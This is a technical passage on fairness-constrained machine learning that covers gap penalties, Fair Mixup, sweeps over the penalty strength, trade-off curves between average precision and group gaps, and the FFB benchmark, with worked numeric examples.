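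A batch also makes the gap look too large on average. Suppose the two groups have the same true mean score and each group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. Samples of 16 people from each group will still differ by about 0.085 on average, and samples of 500 by about 0.015. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, prove that this overestimate affects a broad family of penalties on the distance between two groups' scores. For the squared gap, the excess has a simple form:

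expected squared gap in a batch = true squared gap + (variance of scores in A)/n_A + (variance of scores in B)/n_B.

Gradient descent lowers all three terms, so small batches add an unintended penalty on the spread of scores within each group.

The excess arises because the squared batch means include each person's score multiplied by itself. Rychener and colleagues leave out these products. To do so, they extend each batch until it has at least two members of each group, then reweight the prediction loss to correct for the varying batch size. They developed the correction for a penalty that compares whole distributions, but the same algebra works for the squared difference in mean scores. In a test with 1,413 training cases, batch size heavily affected the results with the uncorrected penalty but barely changed them with the corrected one.

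Other experiments give mixed results on how much batch size matters in practice. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) compared methods on the Adult dataset with batches of 2 and 8, and four of the five competing methods lost the performance they had with the full data. *FairGrad* (2022), which updates the weights of training examples from batch to batch, produced fair linear models on CelebA at every batch size it tried. Its fairness results varied slightly less with larger batches, and the paper recommends using larger batches where possible.

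Many developers avoid the problem by drawing equal numbers from each group. For demographic parity on Adult, Chuang and Mroueh put 500 men and 500 women in each batch. Women make up about a third of the data, but with this sampling they are half of the examples in the prediction loss. Uneven sampling of this kind makes training minimise a reweighted loss (*FairBatch*, 2020), so a run with balanced batches and λ = 0 is not the same as ordinary unconstrained training.

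### Equalised odds and its four cells

For equalised odds, the penalty compares people with the same true label. In the sum version it is

λ × (|difference in mean score among true positives| + |difference in mean score among true negatives|).

With an equalised odds penalty, each batch splits into four cells, one for each combination of group and label. The penalty pushes each person's score up or down with a strength of λ divided by the number of people in their cell. The direction can differ between labels. If group A has the higher mean score among positives and the lower mean among negatives, the penalty lowers the scores of A's positives and raises those of its negatives. If the penalty uses the larger of the two differences instead of their sum, it pushes the scores for only one label at each step.

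A batch may contain few examples of the smallest combination of group and label. A random batch of 1,000 from the Adult dataset contains about 207 high-earning men and 38 high-earning women, so each of these women counts more than five times as much as each of the men in the gap penalty. About 29% of random batches of 32 contain no high-earning women.

Chuang and Mroueh sample 250 people from each combination of sex and income for every batch. High-earning women, who are less than 4% of the data, therefore make up a quarter of each batch, and both men and women appear to have a base rate of one half. As a result, the scores will tend to be too high. A uniform upward shift does not change AP, but it does affect any measure that treats scores as probabilities.

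The penalty also shrinks if predictions for the better-served group get worse. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) addresses this with a different kind of penalty, which tries to widen the margin in log-odds between positive and negative cases for the worst-off of the subgroups defined by age, sex and race. This penalty needs no threshold and aims to separate the cases better, which is the improvement equalised odds needs when one group is harder to predict.

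### Average precision as a training loss

Researchers who plot AP usually train with cross-entropy and calculate AP afterwards. A model with perfect probabilities would do well on both, but an imperfect model can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, doubling everyone's log-odds leaves AP unchanged but can greatly change the cross-entropy.

Average precision (AP) is hard to train on directly for the same reason as a selection rate. The precision at each positive case is calculated by counting the people who score at least as high, and these counts stay constant until two people swap places in the ranking. *Stochastic Optimization of Areas Under Precision-Recall Curves with Provable Convergence* (2021) replaces each yes-or-no comparison of scores with a squared hinge, which is zero when the positive case leads by a chosen margin and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall.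 *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (2022) treats this substitution as one instance of a general class of training problems.

*Smooth-AP* (2020), written for image search, uses a sigmoid with a temperature τ that sets its sharpness. In the eight-person example, a negative scored 0.6 outranks a positive scored 0.4. The exact comparison counts that negative as 1, while the sigmoid with τ = 0.1 counts it as 0.88, with a slope of about 1. With τ = 0.01 the count is almost exactly 1, but the slope is about 0.0000002, so gradient descent would hardly correct the error. Raising τ gives a more useful gradient but a less accurate approximation to AP.

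Training on AP could itself affect the groups differently. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) analyses calibrated models, whose scores match the observed frequency of positives. It proves that as one group's base rate approaches zero, the ranking mistake whose correction would most raise the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates, almost certainly involves only members of the other group. Training on AP would then concentrate on the group with the higher base rate.

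A developer can add a gap penalty to a smoothed AP loss, but published examples appear to be rare, if there are any. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (2021) comes close, because the examples for its framework include both the area under the precision-recall curve and a demographic parity constraint. More work exists on AUC, the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) maximises AUC while limiting differences between groups in similar ranking measures, and *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) extends this work to unreliable group labels. Both define fairness through rankings, so neither directly targets the demographic parity or equalised odds gap.

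### Other penalties and constraints

A covariance penalty discourages correlation between scores and group membership. With two groups coded as 1 and 0, the covariance equals q_A × q_B × (mean score of A − mean score of B), where q_A and q_B are the groups' shares of the data. Penalising its absolute value is therefore the same as penalising the score gap with a smaller λ. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, the effective λ is 16% of the nominal value. The two methods should produce the same trade-off curve, apart from noise.

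Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one variable from another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues estimate it from each batch by adding up the model's probabilities in every subgroup. With two groups and a binary prediction, this estimate depends only on the group shares and mean scores, and it is zero whenever the mean scores are equal. For small gaps it is approximately q_A × q_B × gap² / (2m(1 − m)), where q_A and q_B are the group shares and m is the overall mean score. Its main advantage is that it extends easily to more groups and classes. On Adult, Monnier and colleagues combined sex, race and relationship status into eight groups. A penalty strength of about 0.16 brought all differences in selection rate within 0.2, while equal opportunity needed a strength of about 12.6. They attribute the weaker result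 for equal opportunity to the shortage of positive cases, especially among non-white people.

Kernel penalties compare whole distributions of scores using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. The best known uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Buyl and colleagues include among their baselines. For two groups, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance that Rychener and colleagues use. This squared distance is the average similarity within A plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity across the groups. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the penalty also acts on groups with equal means but different spreads. The calculation involves every pair of people in the batch, so memory use grows with the square of the batch size.

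In adversarial training, the adversary can also predict people's groups from the classifier's score, rather than from the internal features that Zhao and Gordon's adversary used. The two networks train in turn, the adversary to improve these predictions and the classifier to make them worse while still predicting the label well. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the score helps it only if scores differ between groups among people with the same label. A perfect adversary would measure the mutual information between score and group, but a real one may miss some of it, which makes the classifier look fairer than it is. Monnier and colleagues chose counting partly to avoid the extra computation and instability of such methods.

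In constrained optimisation, the developer sets the largest acceptable gap instead of a penalty strength. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) shows how to write demographic parity and equalised odds as sets of such limits. In the reductions approach, an algorithm alternates between raising the penalty on any limit that the current classifier breaks and training a new classifier on examples reweighted to reflect those penalties. The final answer is often a random mixture of the classifiers from different rounds. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes one such method that multiplies each group's violation by the group's share of the data, so that very small groups count for little. A gap penalty instead gives each member of a small group more weight. Chuang and Mroueh object that these game-like methods can be hard to scale to complex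 models.

Recent papers differ on whether a penalty should equalise mean scores or whole distributions. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) argues for full independence, since in regression two groups can have the same mean prediction but very different distributions. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) in effect argue that this is too strict when the goal is equal averages, because a penalty on dependence can keep reducing accuracy after the averages match. They instead penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. When that attribute is continuous, such as age, there are no group means to compute, so a second model has to estimate the average and be updated as the predictor changes. With two groups and a binary decision, equal mean scores are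 enough for demographic parity if each decision is drawn at random with the score as its probability, but not if decisions are made by applying a threshold to the score.

### Fair Mixup

Plotting average precision (AP) against a gap goes back to Chuang and Mroueh's *Fair Mixup*. They began by observing that a model trained with the plain gap penalty can have a small gap on the training data but a larger one on new data. On the Adult dataset, the plain penalty gave a better trade-off between AP and the gap than their own method on the training set, but a worse one on the test set.

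Their explanation is that the plain penalty restricts the model too little. It controls two averages over the training sample, and a flexible network can equalise them in many ways, some of which depend on accidents of that sample. Chuang and Mroueh therefore also control what happens between the groups. They take one person from each group and blend their features:

blended features = t × (features from group 0) + (1 − t) × (features from group 1).

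With t = 1 the blend is the person from group 0, and with t = 0 it is the person from group 1. Let μ(t) be the mean score over all such pairs. As t goes from 0 to 1, μ(t) traces a path from one group's mean score to the other's, and the demographic parity gap is the distance between its endpoints, |μ(0) − μ(1)|. The new penalty is the total distance that μ travels up and down along the way:

path penalty = ∫ |μ′(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1.

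The total path penalty is never smaller than the gap. If the mean score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 halfway along the path and then returns to 0.4, the gap is zero but the path penalty is 0.4. A model with a low path penalty therefore has a small gap on the training sample and nearly constant mean scores along the path.

The slope μ′(t) is the average, over pairs, of the model's gradient at the blended point multiplied by the difference between the two people's features. Standard software can calculate this. To save time, Chuang and Mroueh draw one value of t for each batch instead of computing the whole integral. They add λ times the result to the usual prediction loss on the original people. For equalised odds, they blend only people with the same label, calculate a penalty for each label, and add the two penalties.

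A blend of two photographs may not resemble anything in the real data, so a second version, called manifold mixup, blends the network's internal features instead of its inputs.

#### A comparison with the plain penalty in closed form

In a simplified case, Chuang and Mroueh solve both training problems exactly. The features are fixed, the classifier is linear in them with weights v, and the prediction loss rewards scores in the direction of the label. Both penalties are squared, and a further term with strength λ₂ keeps the weights small. Let d be the difference in mean features between positive and negative cases, and g the difference between the two groups. With λ₁ as the fairness penalty's strength, the solutions are

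- plain penalty: v = (λ₁gg^T + λ₂I)^(−1) d;
- path penalty: v = (λ₁D + λ₂I)^(−1) d.

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is the average of uu^T along the path, where u is the rate at which the mean features change with t. The plain penalty shrinks the part of d that lies along the single direction g, while the path penalty shrinks the parts along every direction in which the mean features move from one group to the other.

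In an example with two features, d = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and both strengths equal to 1, the plain penalty gives v = (0.5, 1). It halves the weight on the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. If the mean features change at a rate of (1, 2) in the first half of the path and (1, −2) in the second half, the second feature ends where it began. The path penalty then gives v = (0.5, 0.2), which reduces the weight on the second feature as well, although the groups do not differ on it.

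If the mean features move in a straight line at constant speed, D equals gg^T and the two solutions are identical. This always happens when a linear model uses the raw features. Any advantage of Fair Mixup in this setting must therefore come from nonlinear features, and the method restricts some directions that carry useful information about the label. Whether that helps on new data has to be tested empirically.

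#### The experiments

Chuang and Mroueh compared Fair Mixup with an unconstrained model, the plain gap penalty and adversarial training. They varied λ and plotted AP against the score versions of both gaps on test data.

The results on Adult are averages over 10 training runs of a small network with 200 hidden units. Each run used a new random split into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, though an appendix gives the split as 80% training and 20% test. Fair Mixup had the best curve for demographic parity throughout, but for equalised odds it was only slightly better than the plain penalty.

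Chuang and Mroueh ran two further checks on Adult, with similar results. In one, they replaced the score gaps with thresholded gaps averaged over nine thresholds. In the other, they reduced the network to 50 hidden units. Fair Mixup still performed best for demographic parity in both checks. For equalised odds, it matched the plain penalty overall and did better only where the gap was small.

The advantage was larger on CelebA, where a ResNet-18 image network was trained to recognise three attributes. Fair Mixup beat the other methods by a wide margin for demographic parity, and blending internal features improved the results further. It also beat them for equalised odds. Men made up only 22.7% of the faces labelled attractive, 18.4% of those with wavy hair and 34.6% of those smiling, so a model could gain accuracy by using sex as a cue.

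The third test used 22,835 online comments that mention Black or Asian people. Annotators had marked 18.8% of the comments mentioning Black people and 6.4% of those mentioning Asian people as toxic. A pretrained language model, BERT, turned each comment into 768 numbers, which a small network used to classify the comment. After 10 retrainings on random splits, Fair Mixup again had the better average curves for both gaps. For the competing methods, the mean score μ(t) rose in the middle of the path and then fell, so the changes partly cancelled out in the gap. For Fair Mixup, μ(t) was nearly a straight line with a small slope.

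The evidence supports Fair Mixup most clearly for demographic parity and for images. On Adult, the equalised odds results are too close to establish a real difference without a measure of uncertainty. The plots of μ(t) fit the proposed explanation, but they do not prove that flatter paths cause the smaller test gaps, because a method that penalises movement along the path will produce flatter paths either way.

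### A later test on calibration

In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tested Fair Mixup on far more groups. They used four years of US census surveys from the ten most populous states to predict whether a person is employed and whether they earn more than their state's median income. This gave 80 combinations of task, state and year, with up to 81 groups based on race and disability. They compared 13 training methods, including versions that isolate single components of Fair Mixup.

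They measured balanced accuracy and multicalibration instead of AP and the two gaps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Multicalibration requires scores to match observed frequencies within every group and every range of scores. For each method, they averaged the percentage gain in balanced accuracy and the percentage reduction in the worst group's calibration error, both relative to ordinary training, so positive numbers are improvements.

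| Training method | Employment, all groups | Income, all groups | Employment, disability only | Income, disability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches, no blending | −2.69 | −3.04 | +2.08 | −12.29 |
| Balanced batches, ordinary loss on blends | −3.31 | −3.10 | +4.50 | −10.80 |
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity | −3.41 | −3.34 | +3.84 | −10.11 |
| Fair Mixup, equalised odds | −2.26 | −3.55 | +1.73 | −11.12 |
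| Plain Mixup | +2.89 | +1.22 | −23.20 | +3.20 |

Plain Mixup blends the data and labels of random pairs of people, with no fairness penalty. It improved on ordinary training in nine of the ten settings that Halevy and colleagues tried. Fair Mixup was worse than ordinary training in nine of the ten, and improved only on the employment task with disability as the single attribute. Halevy and colleagues conclude that Fair Mixup works for the case it was designed for, one fairly large minority group, but the income results show that having one group is not enough.

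The methods in the second and third rows of the table both use balanced batches and blended examples. They differ mainly in that one applies an ordinary prediction loss to the blends and the other applies the path penalty. Their results are within 0.7 points of each other in all four columns. Most of the damage also appears in the first row, where the method uses balanced batches without blending or a penalty. Halevy and colleagues suspect that balancing leaves the model with too few examples from the majority.

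The choice of measure also puts Fair Mixup at a disadvantage. If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's mean score equals its base rate. When base rates differ, a penalty that closes the demographic parity gap must therefore make the scores less calibrated for at least one group. Average losses in balanced accuracy were at most 1.25%, so calibration accounts for most of the large negative numbers. These results are a good reason not to treat Fair Mixup's scores as probabilities for small groups. Halevy and colleagues did not measure AP at a given gap, so their results neither confirm nor refute Fair Mixup's advantage on that measure.

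## Tracing the curve by varying the penalty strength

To draw a trade-off curve, researchers usually train a separate model for each of many values of the penalty strength λ, although some methods train one network for the whole range. How researchers space the values, decide when to stop training, average the runs and select the models can change which method ranks highest.

### The sweep, step by step

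1. Choose a grid of λ values that includes 0 and otherwise rises by a roughly constant factor, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and train a model at each λ. Repeat this with several random seeds and several splits. Eight values and ten repeats make 80 runs for each method.
3. At each λ, use the validation data to choose the other settings, such as the learning rate, and the point at which training stops.
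4. Fix the models, and change nothing after this.
5. Measure the AP and the gap of each model once on the test data.
6. Plot every run, then mark the non-dominated ones.

Wei and Niethammer (2020) point out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that evenly spaced values of λ tend to produce models that clump together on the plot, and they used fifteen values spaced roughly evenly on a log scale. In the earlier example of two groups with evenly spread probabilities, the whole frontier lay between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, so a grid with steps of 0.2 would have produced only its two ends.

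The grid of λ values should extend upward until the gap stops falling or the model becomes useless. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) swept λ for linear and logistic regression on six data sets. As λ grew, their models approached one that gave everybody the same prediction. A second plot, of accuracy and the gap against λ, helps show where this begins. Jain and colleagues draw plots of this kind and warn that training can become unstable when much of the weight shifts from accuracy to fairness.

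Even a logarithmic grid can miss an important part of the curve. In *Position*, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) wanted a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty strengths across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The remedy is to try more values where the result jumps, in this case between penalty strengths of 1 and 2.15.

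The shape of the curve can depend on whether the other hyperparameters are retuned at each λ. Berk and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the strength of ordinary weight regularisation separately for each value. Tuning only at λ = 0 and keeping those settings favours the unconstrained model, so the curve may fall more steeply than it would with retuning.

The number of runs grows quickly. Wei and Niethammer trained at fifteen penalty strengths on each of 100 random splits, so each version of their method needed 1,500 runs per data set, at about half an hour per run. They plotted all the runs, then removed those that were dominated on the test data. On the Adult income data, with sex as the group, 44 runs remained for their better version. Some of the 44 probably remained by luck, since a model is harder to dominate if its test result overstates its performance. Selecting the non-dominated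 models on the validation data and then plotting their test results is safer, even if some of them turn out to be dominated on the test data.

### Penalty strengths have no common scale

In FFB, Han and colleagues' benchmark of fairness training methods, λ ranged from 0.2 to 4 for the gap penalties and from 50 to 1,000 for the HSIC kernel penalty. The larger values don't make HSIC the harsher method, because it uses a squared distance, and squaring shrinks a gap of 0.1 to 0.01.

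The effect of λ depends on how the loss is coded as well as on the choice of penalty. If the code sums the prediction loss over a batch of 1,000 people instead of averaging it, the same λ has a thousandth of the influence. Ramirez and colleagues add that the gap often responds nonlinearly to λ, and that a value that suits one network or task may fail on another.

Wei and Niethammer tried to put the accuracy and fairness terms on a common scale. They trained once for each term alone, recorded the lowest and highest values of both terms across the batches, and rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. They found this step crucial, but many different weights still produced nearly identical models. Comparing two methods at λ = 1 is therefore meaningless, and they have to be compared at equal gap or equal accuracy.

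### Averaging runs

The same problem affects the average of repeated runs of one method, because two seeds can reach quite different gaps at the same λ. In the earlier example, exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, and halving the original gap of 0.25 lowers it by 0.31 points. If one run at some λ closes the gap completely and another leaves it at 0.25, both lie on the frontier. Their average, however, has a gap of 0.125 and a loss of 0.625 points, twice the loss of a single frontier model with that gap. Averaging at equal λ therefore makes an erratic method's trade-off look worse than that of its individual models.

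Averaging at equal gap avoids this. For each seed, the researcher uses validation data to choose the best model with a gap of at most, say, 0.05, then averages the AP of these models over the seeds. Some seeds may have no such model, and leaving them out without saying so would make the method look better than it is. The average also doesn't show how hard it was to reach the target gap. A developer who can do only one training run will want to know the spread at a fixed λ, so both plots are useful.

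### Choosing one model from each curve

Many papers report a single model per method, and the rule for choosing that model can change how the methods rank. Choosing by average precision (AP) or accuracy alone favours less fair models. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) found a wide spread of fairness at every level of accuracy, so its hyperparameter search takes both into account.

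Another rule, in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023), takes the model with the smallest gap among those that keep at least 95% of the unconstrained model's accuracy. This sounds strict, but the share of people in the larger class determines how strict it is. FFB's accuracies and label counts show the effect:

| Data set | Unconstrained accuracy | 95% of that accuracy | Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner label |
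|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| German Credit | 75.4% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| KDDCensus | 94.9% | 90.1% | 93.7% |

On Adult, the rule lets a model lose about two-fifths of its advantage over always predicting the same class. On KDDCensus, a classifier that ignores its input would pass the test and, with a gap of zero, rank first.

A third option is to select the model closest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy with the best fairness. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) describes this practice in research on language models and shows that inconsistent selection rules distort comparisons between methods. The software library *fairlib* (2022) can also use this distance to choose the training epoch, or it can skip selection and return all non-dominated models.

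The distance to the ideal point depends on the units. In the two-group example, moving along the frontier changes the gap by up to 0.25 but accuracy by only 0.0125, so the closest point lies almost exactly at parity. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 moves the closest point to a gap of about 0.10. If the ideal point consists of the best values among the compared methods, adding a method can also change how the existing ones rank.

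### Reducing a curve to one number

AP at a fixed gap is the easiest summary to interpret, especially when a law or company policy sets the limit. It doesn't measure performance at other gaps, and a researcher who picks the limit after seeing the curves can pick one that favours a preferred method.

*Fair Enough* proposes the area under the trade-off curve instead, which removes the need to select a model. The area still depends on the range of gaps that it covers. Suppose that two methods have straight curves between gaps of 0.02 and 0.10:

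| Method | AP at a gap of 0.02 | AP at a gap of 0.10 | Average AP, gaps 0.02 to 0.10 | Average AP, gaps 0.06 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.745 | 0.753 |

The second method does better over the full range, but the first does better over the upper half. Authors who report an area should therefore state the range and show the curves. They should also say how they treat a method that never reaches the smallest gaps, because leaving out that part of the range or filling it with zeros can reverse the ranking.

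Berk and colleagues used a different summary, the "Price of Fairness", to measure how much accuracy falls as fairness increases. Across data sets, their curves had broadly similar shapes, but the size of the trade-off varied. Building separate models for the two groups generally did little to reduce the loss of accuracy.

The gap needs as much explanation as the summary. *Fair Enough* includes a checklist of what authors should report: the number of cases in each combination of group and label, the rate they compare, and how they combine differences across groups and classes.

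### Good models that a weighted sum misses

Training with a gap penalty minimises a weighted sum, and some good models never have the lowest sum. Suppose that a network can produce three models, with the gap and the loss of AP both in percentage points:

| Model | Gap | AP loss | AP loss + λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 6 + 5λ |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 10λ |

No model in the table dominates another. Y beats X only if λ is below 0.8, and it beats Z only if λ is above 1.2, so no λ selects Y. However fine the grid, the sweep jumps from Z to X at λ = 1, where both score 10 and Y scores 11. A developer who can accept a gap of 5 points would end up with X and lose 10 points of AP, although Y would have met the limit with a loss of 6.

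The straight line from X to Z passes through an AP loss of 5 at a gap of 5. Y lies on the worse side of that line, in a dent in the frontier, and a weighted sum can select only models on the outer edge. Wei and Niethammer argue that almost all training-time fairness methods share this limitation. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three decision policies, in which the weighted sum finds the two at the ends and misses the one with the highest value. Evolutionary algorithms can explore dented frontiers, but they scale poorly to large neural networks. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this is why weighted sums dominate in deep learning.

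It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. Zeng and colleagues' convexity result implies that the frontier for all possible classifiers has no dents. Convex problems such as Berk and colleagues' regressions have none either, but the frontier for a neural network of a given design can have them. Ramirez and colleagues note that checking for a dent would require knowing the trade-off curve around the desired gap, which means solving the problem first. The argument also concerns the quantities in the training loss, and most sweeps minimise cross-entropy, so a model in a dent on a plot of AP may still have the lowest training loss at some λ.

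#### Minimising the worse of two terms

Wei and Niethammer replace the sum with the larger of two weighted terms, a method known as Chebyshev scalarisation:

loss = the larger of w × gap and (1 − w) × prediction loss.

With AP loss as the prediction loss and w = 0.5, Y scores 3 while X and Z both score 5. Y has the lowest score for every w between 0.375 and 0.667. In theory, this rule can find every non-dominated model without extra computation. It can also return a model that matches another on one measure and is worse on the other. In Wei and Niethammer's experiments it often produced dominated models, which they attribute mainly to imperfect optimisation.

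Wei and Niethammer's experiments do not show how much the new rule contributes. On Adult, with sex as the group, their method produced 44 non-dominated runs and adversarial training produced 13. But the two methods also used different fairness terms, and the count relied on a causal measure of fairness that only Wei and Niethammer's method had trained on. A larger count is also not necessarily better, since one excellent model can dominate all the rest.

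#### Setting a limit on the gap

A constraint selects Y directly, because Y has the lowest AP loss among the models with a gap of at most 5. To train under such a limit, Ramirez and colleagues suggest letting λ change during training. It starts at zero, rises while the gap exceeds the limit, and falls when there is room to spare:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (gap − limit)).

On the classification task with the 70% target, Ramirez and colleagues tried this rule with 20 step sizes. It hit the target with 15 of them and reached 84% accuracy. The closest fixed penalty that met the requirement reached only 74%. They concede that a finer grid might have contained a suitable fixed penalty, so this result is mostly evidence that the method is easy to tune. Each run took about 5% longer than an ordinary one.

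Dents in the curve are harder to trace. In a one-variable test problem where no fixed penalty finds the right answer, the plain rule for updating λ did not converge. A version that damps the changes in λ found the answer at every limit tested, but damping adds settings to choose. Noisy estimates of the gap from small batches also make λ fluctuate, and a model that meets the limit on the training data may exceed it on new data.

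A developer who needs one particular gap can save many training runs by setting a limit on the gap directly instead of varying the penalty. Tracing the whole curve still takes one run per limit, though choosing the limits directly makes it easier to space the points evenly. The plot should always show the measured gap, not the limit, because the two can differ. For one version of the reductions approach, which trains classifiers on repeatedly reweighted examples, *BiMi Sheets* (2025) states that the difference between two groups can be up to twice the bound the user sets.

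#### Randomising between models

Another way to fill a dent is to toss a coin for each person to choose between X and Z. The mixture's gap and accuracy are the averages of the two models' values, as in the convexity argument for the frontier. Its demographic parity gap is therefore 5 points, and if the table showed losses in accuracy, the mixture would lose 5 points and dominate Y. AP does not average like this because the mixture ranks people using scores from two different models, so the mixture's AP has to be measured.

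*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) produces a random mixture of this kind, and it also offers a grid search over λ that yields a single deterministic model. That model may be less accurate or modestly exceed the limit. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalised odds, so trying fifteen values per dimension takes 225 combinations for equalised odds. According to *FIFA* (2022), practitioners prefer the grid search for large models because the mixture requires storing every intermediate model. The mixture can also give two identical applicants different decisions because it is random.

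Averaging two models' scores removes the need for a coin toss. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) takes a weighted average of the predictions of two models, one trained to predict well and one designed to be fair. With a fixed weight, each group's mean score is the same weighted average of the two models' mean scores for that group. Shifting the weight from one model to the other therefore moves the score version of the demographic parity gap smoothly between the two models' values, without retraining either model. The thresholded gap and AP need not change as evenly.

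### The FFB benchmark

FFB's sweep covers many methods and data sets in 45,079 training runs, which took 14,428 GPU hours. Ten of the 14 main data sets are tables of personal records, including Adult, German Credit and five US census tasks, and the other four are sets of face images. Han and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Jigsaw's online comments.

Besides an unconstrained model, FFB includes

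- gap penalties for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds;
- Prejudice Remover, a penalty on mutual information;
- the HSIC penalty;
- adversarial debiasing, which acts on the classifier's output;
- LAFTR, Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, which acts on internal features.

Han and colleagues reran everything with the same data preparation because published results were too inconsistent to compare. Accuracies in earlier papers differed by as much as 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German Credit.

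#### Which methods did best

Han and colleagues judge that HSIC had the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy or AUC, mainly because of its results on tabular data. Its relative performance declined on images. They base this judgement on scatter plots that combine many data sets, with each result divided by that of the unconstrained model. The division makes data sets comparable, but it magnifies noise wherever the unconstrained gap is close to zero. They do not report an area under the curve or a test of whether HSIC's lead could be due to chance.

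For most methods, a larger λ gave a smaller gap. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered across the plots with no clear trade-off, and adjusting λ did little to control them. This finding can't be generalised to all adversarial training, because LAFTR, which is also adversarial, had the most stable fairness results of any method during training.

On the comments data, varying λ did not control the demographic parity gap even for the other methods, although it changed the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. This can happen if λ changes the overall selection rate. For example, selection rates of 0.48 and 0.40 differ by 0.08, as do rates of 0.28 and 0.20, but the ratio is 0.83 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second.

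Han and colleagues trained image networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million parameters, and neither accuracy nor fairness changed consistently with size.

#### How much the gaps vary

During training on tables and images, fairness measures varied much more between runs than accuracy did. The final results of the unconstrained model show a similar pattern. The figures below are means and standard deviations over ten runs, with different splits and seeds and with sex as the group:

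| | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 45,222 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.854 ± 0.003 | 0.754 ± 0.020 |
| AP | 0.785 ± 0.007 | 0.892 ± 0.011 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.167 ± 0.007 | 0.074 ± 0.044 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.079 ± 0.029 | 0.027 ± 0.018 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.142 ± 0.031 | 0.145 ± 0.116 |

The equalised odds gap is probably the sum of the two differences, because the sum fits the other figures for Adult and the larger difference alone does not.

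On Adult, the standard deviation of the demographic parity gap is about 4% of its mean, compared with 36% for the equal opportunity gap. On German Credit, the standard deviation of the equalised odds gap is 80% of its mean. A run with a gap of 0.05 would therefore not be unusual even without any penalty, so reporting one is very weak evidence that a method works.

Several other standard data sets have the same weakness or hardly any gap to begin with. FFB flags Bank Marketing, German Credit, KDDCensus and three of the five census tasks as poor tests of fairness methods. On the census task of predicting whether someone has moved house, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.0018 (standard deviation 0.0017). Adult, COMPAS, the other two census tasks and the image sets passed.

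#### No validation set

FFB's paper describes training and test sets but no validation set. Training stops when the learning rate has fallen to about 0.00001, so nobody had to pick the best epoch from the test results. But Han and colleagues chose this rule from experience, and they used the same general settings for every method and every λ, which may suit some methods better than others. Picking the best λ from FFB's plots still means choosing a model by its test results.

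The paper gives two versions of the learning-rate schedule. In one, the rate starts at 0.01, falls tenfold every 50 steps and reaches the stopping point after 150 steps. In the other, it starts at 0.001, halves every 50 steps and reaches the stopping point after 350. Because the gaps keep changing during training, anyone repeating the sweep should check which schedule the code uses.

Two benchmarks examine other kinds of methods. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) uses five data sets to test four ways of altering data before training, with a suggested split of 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares algorithms that train under explicit limits. FFB leaves out these algorithms because all its methods minimise a differentiable loss.

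## What average precision and mean scores leave out

Many trade-off plots, including Chuang and Mroueh's, show average precision (AP) against the difference between the groups' mean scores. AP depends only on the order of the scores, while the difference in means also depends on their size. A model can therefore improve its position on the plot without ranking anybody differently.

### Shrinking the scores

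The eight people in the earlier example keep the same ranking if we halve every score or move every score halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3.

| Scores | AP | Score gap | Parity gap at threshold 0.5 | Parity gap with the top half selected | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| Halved | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.631 |
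| Moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.524 |

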